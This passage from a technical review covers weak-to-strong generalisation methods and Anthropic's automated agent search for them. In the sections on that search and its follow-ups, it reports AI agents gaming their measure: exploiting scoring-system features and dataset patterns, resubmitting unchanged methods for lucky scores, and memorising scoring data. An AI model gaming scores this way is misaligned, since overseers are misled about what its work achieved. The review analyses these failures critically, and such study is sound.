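The correct ARC labels also helped when they weren't used to correct the weak labels. With Qwen-1.8B as the supervisor, Lang and colleagues trained the classifier alongside the student but left the weak labels unchanged. Average PGR over the three tasks rose from 0.28 to 0.42, compared with 0.52 for the full method. About 60% of the full method's improvement therefore came without correcting any labels, probably because the extra training made the student's features more useful.

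The classifier's reliability also limits where the method can work. After training on ARC, the classifier ranked a question the student could answer above one the student couldn't answer 89% of the time on SciQ, and about 80% of the time on BoolQ and CosmosQA. On GSM8K it did so 48% of the time, no better than guessing, so using it there would replace weak labels more or less at random.

### Comparing old and new labels

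The supervisor can also help decide which labels to replace. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, study models that learn from example answers written by small language models or by people short of time. Their method splits these answers in half and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new answers for the half it has not seen. An unreliable supervisor compares the old and new answers, and the new ones it prefers replace up to 15% of the data in each round. The student then trains again on the revised data.

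With unreliable supervision, using the comparisons to replace answers worked better than using them for direct preference optimisation, a common way to train a chatbot on preferences. Replacing answers without the comparisons made the results worse.

Comparing the two answers before replacing a label can improve the labels even when the student is less accurate than the supervisor. In the earlier example of a student at 66% and a supervisor at 70%, the student was right in 6 of their 16 disagreements. Replacing all 16 labels with the student's answers would lower the number of correct labels by 4. A judge that picks the right answer 70% of the time would, on average, accept 4.2 of the student's 6 corrections and 3 of its 10 mistakes, a net gain of 1.2 correct labels.

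The comparisons add information because comparing two answers can be easier than writing a good one. They are less useful when the judge shares the errors in the original labels, because it then tends to reject the corrections. Ye and colleagues' method can therefore correct some of a supervisor's mistakes, but not its consistent misjudgements.

### Several supervisors

Averaging several supervisors can cancel errors that they don't share, and it helped Cui and colleagues' student on SciQ. But a plain average gives good and bad supervisors equal weight. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* proposes RAVEN, which learns the weights while it trains the student. Its supervisors are usually copies of one model trained from different random seeds. On unfamiliar data, such copies differ much more in accuracy than they do on familiar data, so the choice of weights matters more.

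As with the mixed label in the confidence loss, the loss on the combined label is a weighted average of the losses on the separate labels. Lowering this combined loss moves weight towards the supervisor whose labels the student predicts best. This works if the student has learned enough to agree most with the most accurate supervisor, but early in training it could favour whichever supervisor's labels happen to match the student's first guesses. RAVEN therefore starts with equal weights and only the examples on which all supervisors agree. It then adds the other examples and alternates between updating the student and updating the weights.

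By the end of training, RAVEN usually gave the most accurate supervisor the highest weight, although it had no correct labels. On data that differed from the supervisors' training data, RAVEN improved on the best competing method by 55% in image classification, 57% in text classification and 33% in preference training. These figures compare methods and do not measure how close the students came to their ceilings. On data like the supervisors' training data, RAVEN matched or slightly beat the other methods.

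Mistakes shared by all the supervisors remain, and the first stage trains the student on them. Giving the most accurate supervisor the most weight may not be best either, because a student inherits some errors and filters out others. Li and Cai therefore choose the weights for each student, using correct labels to estimate which errors it would inherit.

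## Changing the fine-tuning procedure

Experimenters can also change the training procedure without changing the weak labels or the loss. They can first train the student on unlabelled material from the task, train it through a chain of intermediate models, or limit how far its weights move. In other procedures, the student generates its own answers and the weak model only guides it.

### Reading the task text first

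Generative fine-tuning trains the student to predict text from the task before it sees any labels. This is meant to make the relevant concept more salient, so that a few flawed labels can elicit it. In earlier work, a language model trained only to predict the text of online reviews came to represent their sentiment clearly.

Burns and colleagues added a training step for reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning had recovered only about 10% of the gap. Each item in the data was a conversation with two or more replies that people had ranked. The student first learned to predict the text of every conversation and reply, including the lowest-ranked replies, without seeing the rankings. It then trained on weak labels in the usual way.

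PGR rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student improves from 62% to 66%, and the ceiling rises from 80% to 82%, PGR goes from 0.10 to 0.27. Measured against the old ceiling, it would be 0.30. The supervisor had no extra training in the main comparison, but PGR also improved when both supervisor and student had it.

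Stopping training early, at the best point according to the correct labels, brought PGR to about 30% to 40%, similar to the results on language tasks and chess, but about 60% to 70% of the gap still remained.

Some of the gain may also have come from knowledge in the training text. The text could not have revealed the rankings, since it included good and bad replies alike. But people or stronger models may have written some of those replies, so the student could have gained knowledge that neither it nor its supervisor had before. Burns and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with replies from weaker models only. Until someone does, it is unclear how much of the 10 to 20 points came from better elicitation.

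### Several short steps instead of one long one

On chess puzzles, PGR from naive fine-tuning could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size, but it fell as the student grew. Bootstrapping uses intermediate models to keep each supervisor close in size to its student. In Burns and colleagues' version, the weak supervisor labels puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which labels puzzles for a third model, which labels puzzles for the final student. Each step uses 50,000 new puzzles, so no model labels puzzles it has trained on.

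A made-up example shows how much this could help. Suppose the supervisor solves 15% of the puzzles, and three larger models have ceilings of 30%, 45% and 60%. If the supervisor trains the largest model directly with a PGR of 0.05, that model solves about 17%. If each model instead trains the next larger one with a PGR of 0.4, the three students solve 21%, 30.6% and 42.4%. Measured from the original supervisor, the last student's PGR is 0.61.

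In the real experiment, bootstrapping improved PGR most for the larger students. Their accuracy kept rising with size, whereas under naive fine-tuning it had levelled off. Preliminary tests showed only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modelling. Burns and colleagues find this unsurprising, because on those tasks naive PGR stayed roughly level or rose as the distance between the models grew, so taking shorter steps had no advantage.

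That explanation is probably incomplete. If PGR were 0.1 for every step in the chess example, short or long, the chain would still end at 23.4%, compared with 19.5% for the direct step, because each student would learn from a better supervisor than the one before. The preliminary tests on reward modelling could have missed a gain of that size. If there was no gain, an intermediate model must be a worse supervisor than its accuracy suggests. Under the linear theory, this could be because the first student filters out the errors it cannot express. A similar but larger model can probably express the errors that remain in the first student's labels, so later steps have little left to remove.

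### Training again on the student's own labels

In EleutherAI's relabelling experiment, described earlier, the students are all the same size and each learns from the previous one's labels. This was meant to limit overfitting. A second student that imitated the first one's labels perfectly would be no worse than the first, and it might be better if its imitation was imperfect. Two rounds produced no consistent gain.

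The theory predicts this for a linear student with unlimited weak labels. The first student is already the point in its plane closest to the supervisor. Its labels lie in that plane, so a fresh copy trained on them reproduces them.

A ridge penalty makes only a slight difference, because each round shrinks the learned rule again, so several rounds act like one stronger penalty. In the essay example, a penalty that multiplies the rule by 0.9 gives an error of 2.52 after one round and 2.29 after two. But no number of rounds can bring the error below 2.25, which one round with a factor of 0.75 achieves.

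Many rounds could also do harm. EleutherAI expects the student would eventually settle on whatever function is most salient to it, whether or not that function is related to the task.

### Limiting how far the weights move

If the student fell short because it fitted accidental details of the weak labels, then restricting its weights should help. Burns and colleagues tried several restrictions besides the stronger weight decay and dropout already mentioned:

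- LoRA has a rank, which sets how many numbers it trains. At rank 8, it adjusts the 16.8 million weights of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs through just 65,536 numbers.
- Probe-then-fine-tune first trains a linear classifier on the frozen model and only then trains all the layers, so that early training does less damage to the pre-trained features.
- Weight averaging uses a running average of the weights over the course of training.

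None of these improved on naive fine-tuning, and neither did changing the LoRA rank. Having the student rephrase each question and adding a loss term that penalised different answers to the two versions also failed on the language datasets where it was tried. These experiments were preliminary and not fully tuned, so better settings might still help. EleutherAI used rank-8 LoRA for all its models, and most of its students still fell short of their ceilings.

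These null results count against simple overfitting as the main cause of the gap. Restricting the weights helps stop a model from memorising individual examples, but it is much less effective against a systematic error, such as a preference for long answers. The rule behind such an error can be as simple as the correct rule, and learning it requires no larger a change to the weights. Stopping training at the best moment raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 points, so the length of the student's training evidently matters. Capping the size or complexity of the weight change did not reproduce that benefit.

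Burns and colleagues add that their students were already bad at copying their supervisors' errors, so the restrictions had little copying to prevent. Restrictions might matter more for a student that can fit its supervisor closely.

### Refinement

Refinement keeps the weak answers out of the student's training data and uses them only as examples in a prompt. The main version in *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* works as follows.

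1. The experimenters set aside some questions with their weak answers to serve as examples.
2. They put these examples into a prompt, add one of the remaining questions, and have the untrained student answer it.
3. They repeat this for the other remaining questions, then fine-tune the student on its new answers.

The prompt does not contain the weak answer to the question at hand, so the student cannot copy a mistake from it.

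One experiment used weak models to teach a pirate style. Asked who played Billy the Kid in the film *The Left Handed Gun*, the weak model Falcon-7B answered in the right style but wrongly named John Wayne. GPT-3.5, with other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman.

The paper explains this as inference about a hidden concept. Suppose the student starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of its ordinary style over the pirate style, and each example is three times as likely under the pirate style. After five examples, the odds are 243 to 99 in favour of the pirate style, a probability of 71%. After ten, they are about 600 to 1. In the paper's theorem, the weight on wrong concepts also falls exponentially with the number of examples, though more slowly when the supervisor is weaker.

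The paper compared three methods with GPT-4o-mini as the student. Bootstrapping used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the intermediate model. The training on paired answers described earlier replaced the confidence loss. GPT-4o graded the answers on two tests of 100 questions each, giving separate scores from 1 to 10 for content and style. The table shows the results averaged over four weak supervisors.

| Method | TruthfulQA: content | TruthfulQA: style | AlpacaEval: content | AlpacaEval: style |
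|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Bootstrapping | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Substitute for the confidence loss | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

Bootstrapping passed on the supervisors' style along with much of their inaccuracy. Refinement did well on both content and style, although it scored lower than bootstrapping for style on AlpacaEval. Its style scores improved in a variant where the student first described the style of the weak answers in one sentence and then answered new questions in that style.

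A pirate voice is easy to elicit because GPT-4o-mini can already produce one and only needs to be trained to use it. Mathematics was harder. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo on weak solutions often made it substantially worse than the untrained model, while training it on refined solutions made it better. With GPT-4o-mini, refinement still beat naive fine-tuning but brought only a limited gain over the untrained model. The paper argues that a result should count as weak-to-strong generalisation only if the student outperforms its untrained version, which PGR does not test.

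### Why refinement leaves an error

In Somerstep and colleagues' model of hidden concepts, refinement leaves a lasting error because the student sometimes infers the wrong concept from its prompt. If the student recognises the pirate style 90% of the time and otherwise answers in its ordinary style, a tenth of the new labels are in the wrong style, however many questions are refined.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem because the two make different assumptions. In the earlier theorem, the error disappears only as the number of examples in each prompt grows, and the supervisor's bias is assumed not to resemble any of the wrong concepts. Without that second assumption, adding examples could increase the probability the student assigns to a wrong concept. If each weak answer were twice as likely under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten of them would multiply the odds in favour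 of the wrong concept by about 1,000.

Somerstep and colleagues' deconvolution procedure first identifies the concepts, then uses the weak labels only to choose among them. They tried a simple version with GPT-4o-mini on a similar persona task.

1. They collected answers from a student that used a mixture of a wanted and an unwanted persona.
2. They sorted these answers into clusters and chose the cluster most similar to the weak answers.
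3. They fine-tuned the student on that cluster.

The student learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas naive fine-tuning lowered its accuracy and refinement only partly transferred the persona. The weak answers were used only to select a cluster, so their factual mistakes never entered the training data. However, the method requires that the student already give the right kind of answer often enough to form a cluster, and that this cluster be easy to tell from the others. A persona meets both conditions, but correct solutions to difficult mathematics problems may not.

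They also compared methods on GSM8K with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the student. Refinement beat training on weak solutions but fell short of training on GPT-4o's solutions. Part of that shortfall may be because the student learned new knowledge from GPT-4o's solutions, which no refinement method could have drawn out of it.

### Learning from a change in the weak model

In the methods so far, the weak model supplies answers. Two papers from July 2026 instead use the difference between two weak models. Both extend on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own solutions and, at each step, a teacher gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training reduces the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the teacher is less capable than the student, this can lower the student's performance to the teacher's level.

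Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, start with a small model that has learned mathematics by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this kind of training the model tries many solutions, and a program rewards those whose outcome it can verify as correct. They compare the small model's probabilities before and after this training:

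shift = log(p_after) − log(p_before)

The student trains to favour tokens with a positive shift, with a penalty for moving away from its own starting point. In the ideal case it ends up with probabilities proportional to

p_student × (p_after / p_before)^(1/α)

where a larger α keeps it closer to that starting point.

Suppose a solution can continue with a good step or a bad one. The small model gave the good step a probability of 0.3 before its training and 0.5 after it, while the student already gives it 0.7. Imitating the small model would lower the student's probability to 0.5. Applying the shift at α = 1 instead multiplies the student's probability for the good step by 0.5/0.3 and for the bad step by 0.5/0.7. Once the two are rescaled to sum to 1, the good step has a probability of 0.84.

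The shift carries information about correctness because of how the small model trained. Suppose its training maximised the reward minus β times the log-ratio between its new and old probabilities. At the optimum,

log(p_after / p_before) = reward / β − constant

and the constant is the same for every answer to a given question. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.5, the shift of a right answer is higher by 2. The formula applies to whole answers and to training that has reached its optimum. Feng and colleagues use it token by token, as an approximation.

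They tested the method on AIME, a school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. The small model had 1.5 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning raised its own score on the 2024 problems from 28.5% to 51.3%.

| Student | AIME 2024: before | AIME 2024: after | AIME 2025: before | AIME 2025: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3% | 58.3% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7% | 63.1% | 40.5% | 48.8% |
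| Qwen3-4B | 72.5% | 77.6% | 65.6% | 68.8% |

The last two students were better than the small model from the start. When R1-Distill-7B simply imitated the small model, its score on the 2024 problems fell to roughly 50%.

In two comparisons, transfer reached its natural ceiling, the performance of a student trained directly with reinforcement learning. With Qwen3 models in a mode without long reasoning, transferring the change from a 1.7-billion-parameter model brought a 4-billion-parameter one to 63.5% on AIME 2025, matching direct reinforcement learning. R1-Distill-7B did better with transfer than with the same number of steps of direct training. Transfer also took less compute. For 1,500 steps, reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 A100 GPUs for the small model and 320 hours for the large one, while the transfer itself took 4 hours on eight.

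The method needs carefully chosen settings. The best α differed between pairs of models, and a higher average shift did not reliably mean a more accurate student. In one comparison, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each solution gave an average score of 48.8%, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6%. Feng and colleagues suspect that the text late in a long solution is unfamiliar to the small models, which makes the difference between them large but unreliable. They propose a rule that adjusts α automatically, but choosing the other settings well still requires some problems with known answers.

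### Where the correct answers come in

Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add the difference between two weak models to the student's original outputs and use the result as the teacher. *Inference-Time Weak-to-Strong Transfer for Efficient Distillation* (2026) shows that the two July methods share one basic objective. Yu and colleagues tried three pairs of weak models, which differ in how much they rely on correct answers. The student, Qwen3-8B, initially averaged 17.0% on four sets of competition mathematics problems and 57.6% on three programming tests.

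| What the pair contrasts | Correct answers needed | Mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 4B model after and before reinforcement learning | Yes, to train the 4B model | 51.8% | 60.9% |
| A 4B model and a 0.6B model | None | 23.0% | 58.8% |
| A 4B model with a correct hint and with a wrong one | Yes, for the hints | 18.4% | 58.7% |

The first result is by far the largest, but its teacher was smaller than the student, not worse at the task. After reinforcement learning, the 4B teacher scored 48.8% on mathematics, far above the student's initial 17.0%. In the other two rows, the weak models performed worse than the student.

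The contrast between two sizes is the most relevant to whether the gap can close without correct labels. It assumes that whatever distinguishes the 4B model from the 0.6B model will also improve an 8B model. The student gained 6.0 points on mathematics, about a sixth of the gain in the first row, and nearly half of those 6.0 points came from one of the four problem sets. Any mistakes that larger models make more often would transfer along with the improvements. The contrast may also depend partly on earlier supervision, since Qwen3's developers trained their smaller models partly on the outputs of a much larger one.

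*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests transfer to a successor model and from several teachers at once.

In the versions with large gains, the developers have correct labels and use them to train a small model because this takes less compute, so these versions mainly solve the problem of how much compute training requires. In the original experiment, Burns and colleagues' weak supervisors also learned from correct labels. The new methods add a copy of the supervisor from before that training. This lets them separate what the supervisor learned from what it was never able to do, which they could not do from its final answers alone.

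A human supervisor has no such earlier copy. Developers could train a small model on human judgements and transfer the change, but the change would include any human errors the small model had learned. If people consistently preferred confident but wrong explanations, those explanations would have a positive shift, and the student would learn to favour them too.

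## An automated search for methods on one small pair of models

People devised and tuned nearly all the methods described so far. In April 2026, Wen and colleagues at Anthropic gave this work to AI agents, which are language models that can write code, run experiments and decide what to try next. The agents worked on one pair of small models and reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two researchers had tuned by hand. If the agents' result is accurate, better training can close almost the whole gap for this pair.

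### The task and the human baseline

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, which has half a billion parameters. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a newer model with four billion parameters and no fine-tuning. The two were far apart in accuracy, and the supervisor did better than chance. Each training run took less than two hours.

The main task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human judgements. Part of the test data came from the same collections, and the rest from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, two tests for reward models. So a method had to work on unfamiliar kinds of data to score well.

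Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods:

- naive fine-tuning
- training on only the most confident weak labels
- a form of unsupervised elicitation, based on the student's answers to simple prompts
- critic training, in which the student learns by reinforcement learning to write critiques that help the weak supervisor judge

They also tried giving the student a carefully optimised prompt instead of training it. The four methods did not include the confidence loss, and the best of them reached a PGR of 0.23.

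### How the agents searched

The search used nine agents, each a copy of Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store for code. The workspaces contained no correct labels for the student's training data or the test data. To evaluate an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents worked a total of 800 hours over five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

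Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internals or reweighting the data. In a comparison without these directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few similar ideas, mostly ones in which the student trains on its own predictions. Anthropic reports that these undirected agents still reached a PGR of just under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline.

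EleutherAI suggested that plain training may already be close to the limit, partly because of earlier null results from a handful of losses and filters. The benefit of variety in the agents' results suggests that a handful is too small a sample, at least for this pair of models.

More detailed guidance made the agents perform worse. When Wen and colleagues prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents went straight to full experiments without first running quick tests of their assumptions. Giving the agents a long list of specific ideas written in advance also led to much slower progress. These findings come from development runs rather than controlled tests.

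The methods became more complicated early in the search. After that, their complexity hardly changed but PGR kept rising, so the later gains did not come simply from adding more techniques.

### Five of the methods

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail. The method that reached 0.97 is not among them.

| Method | PGR | What it draws from the student | What it draws from the weak labels |
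|---|---|---|---|
| Truth probe and consistency search | 0.93 | A direction in its features, and answers that stay the same when the replies swap places | Which end of the direction means "better", example weights and labels for a short first stage |
| Noise model | 0.78 | Its preferences before training | Evidence to combine with those preferences |
| Selection by fit to the student's embeddings | 0.75 | Which examples it represents as similar | All the training labels |
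| Confident examples first | 0.68 | Nothing beyond ordinary training | The labels and the supervisor's confidence |
| Smoothing of hard-to-learn labels | 0.62 | Its predictions on examples it has not trained on, and how well it learns each label | The labels behind those predictions |

The two highest-scoring methods both use the student's own judgement of which reply is better. The elicitation explanation would predict this, although five hand-picked methods are weak evidence for a trend.

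**The truth probe and consistency search** uses a probe to look for a direction in the student's internal features that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places. A real preference for reply A over reply B should not depend on which comes first. The probe uses no labels, so it does not determine which end of the direction means "better", and the method picks the end that agrees with the majority of the weak labels.

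It then sets a weight for each example, which controls how often the student sees it. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, the weight is the lower one multiplied by a small number. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 and a multiplier of 0.1, the weight would be 0.9 for agreement and 0.07 for disagreement. The student trains on the weak labels for one pass through a sample drawn with these weights.

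The final stage uses no labels at all. The method tries small random changes to the student's weights and moves in the directions that raise a score, averaged over 200 unlabelled training examples:

score = (1 − |p₁ − (1 − p₂)|) × |2p₁ − 1|

Here p₁ is the student's probability that the reply shown first is better, and p₂ is its probability that the other reply is better when that one is shown first. The first factor is higher when the student is consistent, and the second is higher when it is confident. A student with p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2 scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A student that gives a probability of 0.9 to whichever reply comes first scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The method repeats the procedure with 16 random seeds and combines the resulting models' predictions.

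A student that always confidently preferred the longer reply would get a perfect score, so the final stage cannot separate correct preferences from merely consistent ones. It works only if the probe and the short training stage have already led the student to the right concept. The weak labels help identify that concept, and the student supplies most of the answers.

**The noise model** treats each weak label as unreliable evidence about the right answer. It first prompts the untrained student to pick the better reply, using several prompt wordings and both orders of the replies. It then estimates how often the supervisor is wrong, given its confidence, the strength and stability of the student's preference, and whether the two models agree.

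Suppose the student gives reply A a probability of 0.8, but the supervisor prefers B. Suppose also that on pairs like this, the supervisor is estimated to choose B 40% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. Bayes' rule gives the probability that A is better:

(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.70

The corrected label favours A, even though the supervisor chose B. If the supervisor chose B only 5% of the time when A was better and 95% of the time when B was better, the result would be 0.17, and the corrected label would favour B.

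The student trains on the corrected labels. Its new predictions then help to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and correct the labels again, for two rounds in all. The noise model is fitted without ground-truth labels, so its estimates of the supervisor's error rates depend partly on the student's predictions. If the student is consistently wrong about something, the method can treat the supervisor's right answers as errors and replace them with wrong ones.

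**Selection by fit to the student's embeddings** keeps half of the examples and uses plain fine-tuning on them. An embedding is the list of numbers a model uses to represent an example internally. The method favours examples whose weak label a simple classifier can predict from the embedding, whose nearest neighbours have the same label, and which lie in a well-populated region. It also favours labels of moderate confidence, ideally near 0.11 or 0.89. The agents named the method after Shin and colleagues' overlap density, but the method measures something different.

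EleutherAI's similar filter did worse than plain training, possibly because it usually dropped only 10% of the data and used one probe at a time. EleutherAI also looked for an improvement across many datasets, whereas the agent could adjust its filter to suit a single dataset.

**Putting confident examples first** changes only the training schedule. The student trains for two epochs on the half of the data with the most confident labels, then for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate. The lower rate is meant to preserve what the student learned from the more reliable labels.

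This method uses the same weak labels and an ordinary loss, yet its PGR was about three times the best the researchers got from naive fine-tuning or from confident labels alone. Either the schedule matters a lot for this pair, or part of the difference comes from how the agents chose their settings.

**Smoothing hard-to-learn labels** starts by splitting the data in half. A separate copy of the student trains on each half and relabels the other. Another copy then trains on the new labels, and the method records how much the loss on each example falls between the first and last time that copy sees it. A small fall suggests the label contains nothing to learn. The method moves the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest falls towards 0.5, with larger changes for smaller falls. A final student trains on all the data.

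The method misses a supervisor's systematic errors, because these are easy to learn, so the loss on them falls a lot and their labels stay unchanged. It may also weaken good labels on easy examples that the student gets right from the start, because the loss on those falls little.

### Transfer to mathematics and coding

Wen and colleagues then applied two methods from the chat task to two new tasks: judging whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and judging computer programs. Both tests included harder or unfamiliar problems. The researchers adjusted the methods' numerical settings but did not add or remove steps.

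| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| The best method on chat | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The second method | 0.75 | Made results worse |

The second method relies heavily on the student's answers before training, which were much less accurate on coding than on mathematics.

The mathematics result is stronger evidence than the original 0.97, because the search had selected the method for its performance on chat. A method that was just lucky on the chat test would be unlikely to recover 94% of the gap on a different task. The 94% may still be slightly high if the researchers chose the settings using scores on the same test.

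On coding, the best method recovered about half of the gap, twice as much as the human-tuned baseline. The rest may remain because the student knows less about code, so correct labels teach it more, or because the method is worse at eliciting what the student does know. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a far larger model, with Anthropic's production training system. The task was again to judge which chat reply was more helpful. The best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

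Accounts differ on which method this was. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective one, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed in production. But the technical report identifies it as the noise model, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models. If the technical report is right, nobody has published a test of the 0.97 method at this scale.

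The researchers' explanation is that the student's preferences before training were too weak to correct the labels. In the earlier example, a student that gave reply A a probability of 0.8 could reverse a weak label that favoured B. A probability close to 0.5 barely changes the label. If the student gave A only 0.52, the same calculation would produce 0.38, which still favours B.

Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out opinions the model had. They had it answer with a single letter, A or B, without reasoning first. A better prompt might have produced stronger preferences, but until someone tries one, the trial is a null result for one method with one kind of prompt. The trial also gives no PGR, so it does not show how large the gap was or how much of it remained.

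### How the test set became a validation set

Researchers use a validation set to choose between methods, and are supposed to use a test set only once, to measure the method they chose. The agents could submit predictions for the test data as often as they liked and see the PGR each time. They used these scores to decide which ideas and settings to keep, so the test set served as a validation set, and the best score on it is biased upwards.

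Suppose, for illustration, that repeated runs of one method have PGRs with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 10 runs will be about 0.08 above the method's average, and the best of 100 runs about 0.13 above it. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one.

Chance of this kind could explain part of the 0.97, but hardly the whole rise from 0.23. For that, scores would have to vary enormously from seed to seed, and the method would then have been unlikely to do so well on mathematics.

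Agents also exploited patterns in the datasets and features of the scoring system to get good scores without learning from the weak supervisor. Anthropic detected and disqualified the entries that did this. These shortcuts were common on mathematics and coding, so the researchers used the chat task for the main search. Limiting submissions did little to prevent the shortcuts unless the limit was extremely strict, around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

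Test data from another source did not reliably expose the shortcuts either. In mathematics and coding, some methods that relied on patterns in the training data also did well on the harder test problems, because those problems contained the same patterns. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) cite this search as an example of early-stage automation, in which agents optimise a measure while people judge whether the results generalise and whether the agents are gaming the measure. They also argue that when agents optimise their work to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes tend to be those that reviewers are least likely to notice. Something similar could happen in this search, because disqualifying the shortcuts that people noticed would leave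 any others among the highest scores.

### Later searches with better controls

Anthropic has released the code and datasets, but no other group appears to have published a replication. The closest follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), shares two researchers with the April project. Its agents trained small models to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. This is a different problem from weak-to-strong generalisation, but the experiment had many of the controls the earlier one lacked.

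The agents optimised three to five benchmarks at once and never saw the test questions. The researchers kept one more benchmark hidden and used it to choose among the leading methods. They then tested the chosen method on simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice. An automated monitor read each method's code before the agent could run it.

For all ten behaviours, the agents' top-ranked method did better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Automated searches can therefore find improvements that carry over to new data. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs for cheating, such as resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

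*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the study under another title, describes agents trying to make a model ignore malicious instructions hidden in the text it was processing. The agents optimised only one benchmark. Their best method closed 70.9% of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score on that benchmark. On two other benchmarks, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, where the negative figure means the model became worse.

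This result shows how misleading a high score from a search can be, but it doesn't imply that the 0.97 would fall in the same way. The chat test combined data from four sources, and the method had already worked on mathematics. In separate experiments on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), how well the agents' methods generalised depended on which benchmark they had optimised for. The researchers found this hard to predict and recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible.

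The choice of agent may also matter. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes twelve runs in which agents wrote programs to analyse transcripts of Quran recitation. One leading agent consistently kept its programs general, even when this lowered its score. Another scored better because it reduced its error as far as it could, partly by memorising the data used for scoring.

### The ceiling behind the 0.97

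Some of the agents' techniques would probably raise the ceiling as well as the student's accuracy. The method with a PGR of 0.93, for example, combines 16 models and averages each prediction over both orders of the replies. These steps usually improve accuracy whether the labels are weak or correct.

Suppose the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling model scores 80%. A PGR of 0.97 then corresponds to a student accuracy of 79.4%. If the same averaging raised the ceiling to 82%, PGR would fall to 0.88 with no change in the student's accuracy, and more of the gap caused by weak labels would remain. The ceiling model should therefore get the same treatment as the student, wherever the method allows it, when measuring that gap.

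The unfamiliar test data could also make the ceiling easier to match, because what a model learns from correct HelpSteer labels may not help on RM-Bench or RewardBench 2. A method that relies more on the student's pre-trained knowledge would lose less performance on unfamiliar data. Separate PGRs for the familiar and unfamiliar test data would show how large this effect is.

Results on other preference data might differ again, even among datasets that all concern helpful replies. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* reports on a Qwen3-8B student trained on HelpSteer3 with a Qwen3-1.7B supervisor, using a method that keeps the student's internal features close to their pre-trained values. The student was 0.33 points more accurate than its supervisor on HelpSteer3 and 4.69 points more accurate on UltraFeedback, another helpfulness dataset, but 2.61 points less accurate on Anthropic's helpfulness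 data.

Despite these doubts, the results are hard to reconcile with a large fixed gap imposed by this student and these weak labels. With the same student and supervisor, changes to training raised PGR several times over on chat and to 0.94 on mathematics. Most of the shortfall left by the human-tuned methods on those two tasks therefore came from how the student was trained. The coding result is more compatible with a gap caused by the student or its labels.

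The search is weaker evidence on whether a gap can close without any correct labels. The finished methods do not use them, but the agents' PGR scores were all calculated from correct test labels, and those scores determined which methods were kept. A supervisor with no correct labels could reuse a method found this way, as the researchers did on mathematics. It is unknown whether the method would still work on a much larger model, and Wen and colleagues expect some methods to depend on model size. Approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in a prompt mostly failed with their small models, but might succeed with more capable ones.

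## Telling whether a method has helped

Calculating PGR requires correct labels, which developers don't have if they turned to weak supervision because nobody could supply them. They still have to choose a loss, its settings and when to stop training, but nearly all the published advice on these choices comes from experiments that checked students against correct answers.

### Where correct labels enter

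Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against correct labels many times while developing their methods. They gave their confidence loss a higher weight for the largest students, so a developer with a still larger model would have to guess the right value. The choice of method matters more than this weight, and the best method varied by task. The confidence loss worked best on language tasks, bootstrapping on chess puzzles and generative fine-tuning on reward modelling. Without correct labels, a developer with a fourth kind of task would not know which to pick.

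To limit the resulting bias, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks throughout the project. This guards against reporting settings that happened to suit the test data. It also shows that settings picked with correct labels on some tasks can work on other tasks and on a larger model. But this evidence covers only one family of tasks, and the best method for language tasks was not the best one for chess.

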